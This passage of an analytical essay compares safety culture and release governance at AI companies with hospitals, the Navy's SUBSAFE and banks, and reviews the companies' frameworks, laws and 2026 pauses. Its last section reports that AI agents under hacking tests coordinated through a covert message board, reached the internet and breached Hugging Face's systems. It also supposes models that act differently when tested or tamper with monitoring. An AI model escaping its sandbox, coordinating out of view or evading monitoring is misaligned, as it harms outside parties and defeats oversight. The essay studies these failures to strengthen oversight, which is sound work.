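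An overall score for high reliability may also hide which practices matter. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 children's hospitals and found no link between their overall scores and serious harm. Hospitals that scored higher on the survey's safety-culture section did have less harm. But the results cover only 25 of the 95 hospitals invited, and a single survey cannot show whether good culture prevents harm or a good record makes staff feel better about their culture.

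### Infections in Michigan and England

A central catheter is a tube that ends at or near the heart and can let bacteria into the blood. In 2004, a group of intensive care units, most of them in Michigan, began working together to prevent these infections. Staff were to wash their hands, use full protective coverings, clean the skin with a disinfectant called chlorhexidine, avoid placing catheters in the groin, and remove any that patients no longer needed. They kept the supplies together in a cart and worked from a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues were to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. The units also ran a wider programme to improve their safety culture.

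Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, analysed 103 ICUs. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. In a model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the rate fell by 66%.

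The main weakness is that the study had no comparison group. Every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date, so the researchers could not assign units at random. Also, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the project, although the fall was even larger among the 53 with complete records. It is also unknown how much the culture programme contributed, because disinfection improved at the same time as teamwork. Only 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits at the start. The researchers then wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 64% had it in their carts.

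English hospitals tried to repeat Michigan's result with a stronger design. Intensive care units joined in groups over two years, so researchers could compare units that had started with units still waiting. Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013) studied 223 units in *'Matching Michigan'* and found that infections fell significantly in both groups. The rate in English adult units dropped by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, although hospitals varied widely in how they detected and reported infections. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made the English programme seem almost as successful as Michigan's.

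Washing hands and disinfecting skin may still have prevented infections in every group. Earlier national campaigns had promoted similar practices, so the waiting units may already have adopted many of them. But the result casts doubt on how much the new programme added. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and Tarrant (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, studied the programme inside the hospitals and found that staff saw it as an initiative handed down by a regulator, whereas the teams in Michigan had volunteered.

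### A checklist that Ontario required

Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist together to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. The pilot study, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

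A much larger test came from Ontario, which required hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

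These figures are hard to reconcile with the pilot's near-halving of deaths, but they are compatible with a smaller benefit. The statistical range runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the observed difference was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the later period.

Critics questioned whether Ontario's surgical teams had really used the checklist. Hospitals reported complying at least 98% of the time, but Lucian Leape of Harvard thought such figures unlikely (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*). At one Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Ontario also did not require team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

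Four surgeons debated the evidence for surgical checklists in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande defended the checklist but said that hospitals need time and support to use it well. In Scotland, where a national programme provided both, deaths after surgery fell by 39%, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training had 22% fewer deaths. David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that South Carolina as a whole saw no effect, and that hospitals able to finish a long programme probably differ from others in ways that also reduce deaths. They still recommended checklists because checklists help teams communicate.

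An AI company would face the same uncertainty. If it requires every team to fill in a form before a test, it may soon have records of perfect compliance even though no one has thought harder about the danger.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Organizations often start a safety programme after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually closer to average whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 100 hospitals each average ten serious events a year, and the number varies only by chance. In any year, about 14 of the hospitals will have 14 or more events, and those hospitals will average about 15. If they then start a programme that has no effect, their average will still fall to about ten the next year, and the programme will seem to have cut serious events by a third.

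The Navy's comparison avoids most of this problem because it covers 48 years before SUBSAFE. A company that redesigns its testing after one embarrassing incident and then has a quiet year has no such long record to compare that year against.

A safety programme can also change what gets reported. A good one encourages people to admit errors, so the recorded number may rise while the real number falls. Recorded adverse events rose slightly at the VA facilities in the high-reliability programme while they fell elsewhere, but nobody can tell from those numbers alone whether patients were worse off. The count can also fall without any improvement in safety if managers start to classify borderline events as minor. Submarine sinkings are better evidence because a navy cannot overlook or reclassify them.

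Safety-culture programmes often coincide with other improvements, such as the use of chlorhexidine in Michigan. SUBSAFE combined audits and training with new design requirements, so we cannot use its record to separate the effect of culture from that of better engineering. Selective publication also biases the evidence. Six of the Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after they introduced the checklist, and three had significantly more. If only the first six had published their results, readers would not have seen the three increases.

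Together, the studies are good evidence that organizations can reduce specific, well-understood accidents when they combine a known remedy with firm routines for applying it. They are much weaker evidence that improving safety culture in general reduces serious harm by itself.

### How long the changes took

| Programme | Time | Change over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan infection project | About 3 months to introduce, then 18 months of follow-up | The median rate reached zero within 3 months, and the average kept falling |
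| Children's hospitals | 3 years | Serious safety events fell by 32% |
| Genesis Health System | 9 years | Serious safety events fell steadily |
| SUBSAFE | 8 months to the first certification rules, then 11 years and 37 changes before a settled manual | The Navy lost one submarine, which it had not certified |

A team can learn a specific procedure within months, but the broader programmes took years. Raemon suspects that the Genesis graph exaggerates the improvement and uses it only as a rough lower bound on how long an organization might need to become highly reliable. AI companies release new models every few months. If a company released one every six months and needed nine years to become highly reliable, it would release 18 models in that time.

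An organization can also lose the safety culture it has built. Sullivan says that by the mid-1980s, after two decades of SUBSAFE, reviewers found that past success had made people complacent, and they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up an independent safety office in 1985 and tightened its audits. An AI company will likewise have to keep funding work on its culture after that work succeeds, and a company that waits for clear signs of danger before it begins will probably start too late.

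### Manheim's doubts

The researcher David Manheim wants AI companies to build a safety culture, because audits and standards turn into box-ticking at companies that do not care about safety. But Manheim doubts that AI companies can simply copy other industries.

One reason is that AI companies have few routines to build a culture around. A nurse can follow the same steps for every catheter, and submarine staff can repeat their training every year. Most of the AI risks that worry Manheim are rare or lie in the future, so staff have little chance to practise handling them. AI failures also tend to hurt people outside the company, and the researchers responsible may only read about the harm. Submarine designers and senior managers, by contrast, often go to sea on a new boat's first trials and share the crew's danger if a joint fails.

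AI companies have also taken their habits from academia and start-ups, which did not prepare them for this work. Academic AI researchers valued openness, and few considered the risks of their own work, while people in start-ups learned to move fast and break things. Such habits are hard to change once they take hold, and Manheim thinks the companies are not hiring enough people who care about safety culture to change them.

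Finally, AI companies lack a shared commitment to putting safety first. Manheim contrasts them with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where everyone accepts that work stops when there is a safety problem. People in AI disagree about what the main risks are, and Manheim says the companies do not put safety ahead of profit.

The point about routines has weakened, because everyday work with AI agents now gives staff plenty of small failures to examine. The contrast with hospitals also makes hospitals look better than they are. Morales and colleagues cite an estimate that healthcare errors kill about 100,000 people a year in the United States, so agreeing that safety matters is not enough to make an organization safe. Manheim's point about who gets hurt is harder to answer, because developers are still not exposed to the harm, however much practice they get.

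Manheim suggests that companies use risk analysis to identify dangers before they appear, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and bring in auditors. If teams do this on a regular schedule, it can become a routine that reinforces the safety culture. Manheim thinks audits help most once a company already takes safety seriously, but even a reluctant company may find it harder to ignore a problem once everyone knows about it. None of this works without real support from the industry's leaders.

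### A technology that may resist its overseers

AI companies face difficulties that submarine builders do not. Engineers know what pressure a hull must withstand and can test a weld against it, but AI developers have no equally clear specification for a model's behaviour. Submarines last for decades, and the Navy can keep one certified by controlling every repair, whereas an AI company may replace a model before fully understanding how it fails.

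The most unusual difficulty is that a model may act against the people who oversee it. It might behave better when it recognizes a test, or alter its own monitoring records if it has access to them. People who investigate errors in other industries can assume that hazards such as bacteria and seawater are not trying to mislead them, but AI staff may not always be able to assume this about a model.

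The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in 2018 that these practices matter for AI anyway, because human organizations deploy every AI system. In high-risk uses, he argued, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organization. On this view, competent people are more necessary when the model is poorly understood. Dietterich explains why companies need reliability, but not whether they can achieve it.

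*Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and argues that AI is not an exception. Large software systems have always surprised their makers, and a faulty update to security software in 2024 disrupted transport and banking around the world. Yet big internet companies keep their services reliable while constantly changing the software. They use a practice called site reliability engineering, in which engineers rehearse disasters, investigate failures without assigning blame, and agree in advance on when to delay a launch.

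One of its main tools is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes over 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

This is good evidence that organizations can manage technology that changes quickly. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because outages are easy to see, happen often enough to measure and cost the company money immediately. A model's hidden tendency to deceive may have none of these features. *Unsafe at any AUC* distinguishes site reliability engineering, which accepts some failure, from safety work, which tries to avoid certain kinds of loss altogether. It adds that regulators or others outside the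 company may have to step in where safety conflicts with the company's interests.

The comparison also doesn't cover a model that resists oversight. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects discussion of danger from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from harm in real systems. But companies have some experience with insiders who may be dishonest. A bank can require one employee to approve a payment that another has requested, and an AI company could likewise keep its monitoring records where the model cannot change them. A second copy of the same model would be a poor approver, because it might share the first one's faults.

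### Which practices need a stable technology

Some of the most successful safety practices depend on conditions staying the same. SUBSAFE's certificates are useful because a weld that is sound today will probably be sound next month, and the Navy reinspects it on a schedule. Michigan's checklist covered five procedures that researchers had already linked to fewer infections. A yearly count of serious events can show progress only if people keep the same definition and do roughly the same work. An AI company that certifies a model should therefore treat the certificate as lapsed when a change to the model, its tools or its use could affect the result.

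Checklists still suit the parts of AI work that change slowly. Before each test, whether the model is new or old, staff can confirm that the test environment has no route to the internet, that the monitoring works and that someone is on call. A checklist of the model's possible bad behaviours is more likely to become outdated, and a team that trusts it may overlook new ones.

Other practices do not require anyone to know in advance how the technology will fail, so a company can use them even with a model it has just finished training. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts. In a drill, engineers cause a fault on purpose and see whether their colleagues notice it and recover. Teams can also record why they made each important decision, so investigators can later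 trace a failure back to it.

The Navy's separation of engineering authority from responsibility for the schedule also transfers to AI companies. The people who set the standard for a new model may have to revise it often, but they can do so without answering to the manager who wants to release the model. Staff can also report near misses whatever model they are using, as long as someone has time to read the reports.

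There is less evidence that these adaptable practices improve outcomes than there is for Michigan's handwashing and disinfectant. None of the hospital studies measured the effect of premortems or drills by themselves, and the Navy introduced independent authority along with many other changes. Companies can also turn these practices into empty rituals. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which one team member was assigned to argue against the others. This made little difference when the dissent was not genuine or the rest of the team regarded it as a formality. An AI company that appoints an internal critic should choose someone with real doubts and give that person access to the evidence, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

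## Who can stop a training run or a release?

In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the manager in charge of a submarine's schedule cannot waive its safety standards, because a separate engineering authority decides on every exception. The published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind separate the two jobs less clearly. Senior managers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and safety staff mostly supply evidence and advice.

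Most large developers have written down when they would stop, but these conditions have little force unless someone has the power to apply them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include conditions for halting a release and for halting development, and some form of internal and external oversight, although METR notes that each policy takes its own approach to risk.

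### A decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and it then needs strong safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

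Suppose a new model does well on OpenAI's automated hacking tests. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, more checks or stronger safeguards.

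The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group depends heavily on the managers it advises. The managers appoint its members and chair for one-year terms and choose whether to reappoint them. They can also make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Managers would find it hard to hide an override from employees, who can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. But the framework doesn't require managers to tell the board committee when they reject the group's advice, so the committee may have to ask.

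Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's procedure for raising concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct confirmed breaches, but does not promise to tell the board or the public about them. The framework gives employees no right to halt a run themselves, whereas a sailor on an aircraft carrier can halt flight operations. The 2025 version of the framework gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards. Such attacks can expose weak safeguards, but drills can also show whether staff know whom to call in an emergency.

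In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for disaster than the older framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers risks that the older framework does not track, such as large-scale manipulation of public opinion. It refers readers to the older framework for the details of who decides on a release, and OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

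### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. It relies on risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing, and it provides for outside review of those reports.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied decisions more closely to individual models. The 2025 edition committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, which gave one safety official a say in the decision itself. Nobody on OpenAI's advisory group has that. The two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Staff could report breaches to the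 officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board about serious ones.

The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The trustees are therefore among the few people with power over Anthropic who do not gain directly when its shares rise. The founders control almost every other shareholder vote.

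Version 3.0 of the policy gave the trust a more active role in one kind of decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for continuing rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. For example, if other companies' models already create a 10% chance of some disaster and Anthropic's model would raise it to 11%, the marginal risk is one percentage point.

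Each company can correctly argue that its marginal risk is small, even when the companies together create a serious danger. If five companies each add one percentage point to a 10% chance of disaster, the chance rises to 15%. Anthropic's risk reports give both the company's marginal risk and the industry's overall risk, so, as GovAI points out, the company can warn that the overall risk is too high even while it decides to proceed. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival, but unlike Anthropic, it does not need a second body's consent.

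Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that takes place before staff use a new model internally. The report also includes an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's argument that its models are safe. Claude may well catch mistakes in the argument, but it cannot be an independent check, because one of the dangers under review is that Anthropic's models might mislead the people who oversee them.

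These rules change often, so it matters who approves revisions. Anthropic's version 3.3 took effect on May 26, 2026, only six weeks before version 3.4, and the August report lists further changes to thresholds and to how the company reviews its risk reports. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the board approved revisions after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designate decides on revisions after the advisory group makes a recommendation. This means the people OpenAI's rules restrain can change those rules unless the board reverses the decision.

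### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils rather than a single officer. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and earlier warning levels that trigger a response plan. Under the February 2025 version, such a plan could be approved by, for example, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 revision added reviews of some large internal deployments. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company must review a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

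A council can bring together more kinds of expertise than one officer has, and no member has to oppose a popular product alone. But an outsider cannot easily tell who would be accountable for a bad decision, especially when the framework lists several councils as examples.

| Step | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2025 procedure, with the 3.0 addition) | Google DeepMind (2025 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
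| Who assesses the risk? | Staff who run the tests and write the reports | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff who test the model against warning levels |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, through written reports | Staff, through a response plan or safety case |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body, such as a council |
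| Who can overrule or block? | The board | The board; also the trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | No higher body named |
| Who hears of a breach? | The company, through its procedure for raising concerns | The officer, who tells the board about serious breaches | No route named, though the company aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

### Owners, challengers and auditors

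Banks and many other regulated businesses divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence. The teams that do the work are responsible for its risks. A separate risk team sets limits and challenges those teams. Internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to managers, check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

At a bank, for example, a loan officer is responsible for the loans they make. The risk department can object that too many loans go to property developers. An auditor later examines whether the department saw the figures in time and whether anyone acted on the objection. SUBSAFE uses the same division, with a programme manager, an engineering authority and an audit office.

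In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues adapt the arrangement to AI. They propose named risk owners, a central risk function that advises and challenges those owners, independent auditors and board oversight. Suppose the head of a research group wants to continue a training run after a monitor has flagged odd behaviour. As the risk owner, the head has to show that the safeguards work. A risk officer outside the group can dispute the evidence and take the disagreement to the board. An auditor can later check whether the officer saw the full record before the run resumed.

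OpenAI has the beginnings of the first two groups. Its managers make the final decision, and the advisory group challenges them, though the managers choose its members. The third group is mostly missing from OpenAI's published rules. They provide for independent audits of security controls, such as who can copy a model, but not of whether managers and the advisory group followed the decision procedure. OpenAI's newer framework requires the company to review the framework at least once a year, with its lawyers overseeing any updates, but an auditor would check whether people followed it.

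Formal separation does not guarantee good oversight. Many banks had risk departments and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and some of them still took ruinous risks. If everyone ignores the risk officer, the role only adds paperwork, and an auditor who does not understand AI may check only that the forms are complete. Separation still helps prevent one kind of failure, because a manager who wants to launch a product is no longer the only person who judges whether it is ready.

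### Should safety staff sit inside research?

Safety staff who work closely with a training team learn more about the model, but they may also have more to lose by objecting. A researcher who helped train a model may notice that it behaves differently after a small change, while an independent evaluator may not learn about the change until the model is finished. The researcher, however, has spent months on the model, and the research manager may decide whether that person gets promoted.

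OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, initially repeated that account and argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

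The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams took on these subjects. That may well improve their knowledge, because a hacking specialist can learn a lot from the people training a model to write code. The drawback appears when risks combine. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model that is good at hacking may be able to switch off the monitoring OpenAI relies on to contain the model's other abilities. Somebody has to look at the whole model, and under the arrangement the spokesperson described, this falls to Jain and the advisory group.

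Anthropic faced a similar choice in October 2024, when it named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Few people could have understood the models better or had more influence with the other founders. But Kaplan also had a senior role in the research that the officer was supposed to restrain.

Companies can ease the conflict between independence and close knowledge of the work by having evaluators work alongside researchers but report to someone else. An evaluator can attend the research group's meetings and see every intermediate version of the model, while a manager outside research sets the evaluator's pay and decides on promotion. SUBSAFE's engineers know submarines well, even though they do not answer to the person in charge of the schedule. The arrangement is harder to maintain at an AI company, where many employees own shares whose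 value depends on successful releases. A separate reporting line does not remove that financial interest, which is one reason to involve trustees or outside reviewers who do not hold shares.

### What the law requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most detailed legal text on these questions. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them.

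The code asks signatories to assign four responsibilities, which closely resemble the three lines plus a board:

- **Oversight** of how the company manages risk, by a committee of the board or another suitable body.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by managers such as the head of research or of product.
- **Support and monitoring**, by at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
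- **Assurance** that the whole process works, by someone such as a head of internal audit.

The third item addresses the conflict between independence and knowledge. A chief science officer who runs research could be responsible for the risks but could not also be the executive who monitors how the company handles them. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

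The code also covers risk culture: leaders should make clear that safety matters, let staff challenge decisions, and avoid incentives that reward excessive risk-taking. It suggests signs of success, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. Legal texts rarely go into this much detail about how people at a company treat one another. A regulator will find it much easier to check whether a company has a risk officer than whether anyone listens to that officer.

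OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for following the code, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI's public framework does not name the executive who does the monitoring or the person who provides assurance. The framework summarizes a longer document, so the company may have assigned both jobs without publishing the names.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves companies more freedom. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices for ensuring staff carry it out. The law also requires them to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise certain concerns. It does not specify who should decide on a release or whether that person must be independent of the product team. A company could therefore comply while giving every decision to its chief executive,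 as long as it said so and acted accordingly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the value of an early release, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it far more.

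Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such state requirement (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Until the audits begin, US state law mostly holds companies to rules that they write and check themselves.

These laws have encouraged companies to keep two sets of rules. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, according to TensorFeed, and OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. Under OpenAI's older, voluntary framework, the company must "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its legal framework describes the top tier of hacking ability in nearly identical words but omits this requirement.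 There, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A regulator might therefore find it easier to enforce a rule about releases than one about training, although SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

### When companies have stopped

Until the summer of 2026, there was little public evidence that anybody would use these powers. OpenAI then used them several times in quick succession. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes how the company suspended its own staff's access to a model designed to work on tasks for long periods, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

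After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Staff then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. By August 10, the company had halted some internal activities involving a new model, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

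The largest stop became public on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no date for resuming it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI acknowledged that the pause came at great cost and delayed its research.

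It is less clear that OpenAI followed its written rule. The framework calls for halting development once a model is Critical, but some work on Astra continued in the company's most secure environments. OpenAI could argue that those environments already had the safeguards the rule demands, but the 2025 framework never defined those safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, yet in August it was still rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards for its release.

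In the Alignment Forum discussion *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critic calls OpenAI's condition for ending a halt circular. Development must stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI also writes the standard. The board committee can review the decision, but outsiders cannot judge that review without knowing the standard the committee applied. The critic wants companies to publish the criteria before they decide that a model is Critical. This seems right, for the same reason that companies should settle thresholds before a training run.

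OpenAI has since moved towards a stricter default. On September 28, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The people who want to continue a run would have to show why it is safe, whereas engineers before the Challenger launch had to prove that flying was unsafe. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By October 23, it was describing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it would resume frontier training with stronger defences.

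The company can now also stop work quickly. It published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18. A Japanese news report on the overview, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. A human decision can take much longer. Under rules announced in August, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work.

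*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported Anthropic's largest public stop. On November 30, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its planned stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A company about to sell shares has strong reasons to avoid such an announcement, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to accept a financial cost. But a pause in general release does not by itself stop training or internal use, where some of the danger arises.

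Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The pauses of 2026 are evidence that company leaders are willing to do so, but not that a safety official could stop a run or a release that the chief executive wanted to continue. OpenAI's August statement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so readers cannot tell whether the group proposed the pause, supported it or learned of it afterwards. OpenAI already keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Publishing that record beside the chief executive's decision, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders see what happens when the group and the chief executive disagree.

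## Why did early warnings not stop the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 followed a failure that its staff had several chances to prevent. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this or noticed it while it was happening, but staff had seen parts of the problem three times in the previous six weeks.

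OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account on August 26. The security company CrowdStrike checked the key findings, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research studied how the models had behaved, but most public information about what OpenAI's employees decided, and why, still comes from OpenAI itself.

### Three chances in six weeks

In May, some agents OpenAI was training could not complete some of their tasks because they could not access the files they needed. According to OpenAI, on May 12 one agent left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately now had a message board. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

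On June 27 a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found the agents using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation, and it ran for another week.

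OpenAI does not explain that advice. Possibly, because a test of hacking ability may well set off security alarms, an alarm looked like a sign that the test was working. Normalization of deviance often begins with a plausible explanation like this. But this explanation could not account for the messages that responders had already found agents sending one another, which the test did not require.

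Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that an intruder had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found, and had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening the incident. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6, and the hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

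The response was fast and competent as a software repair. But its leaders did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, called this kind of failure structural secrecy.

The gap mattered because repairing the service did not change the model. OpenAI had trained one of its research models during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. On July 8, a day after the restart, agents running on that model found new ways to do both. Leaders who thought the problem was a faulty program had no reason to do more than fix it. If they had known what the agents had been doing since May, they would have had reason to ask whether the model would look for another way out, and to keep the evaluations off until they had an answer.

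Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases dating back to the previous October, which OpenAI made public in September. In October and again in January, models had uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. Either staff noticed this at the time and had months of warning that models would send material to outside sites without permission, or they did not notice and OpenAI's monitoring had a large gap long before the summer.

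### Nine days from breach to explanation

The agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

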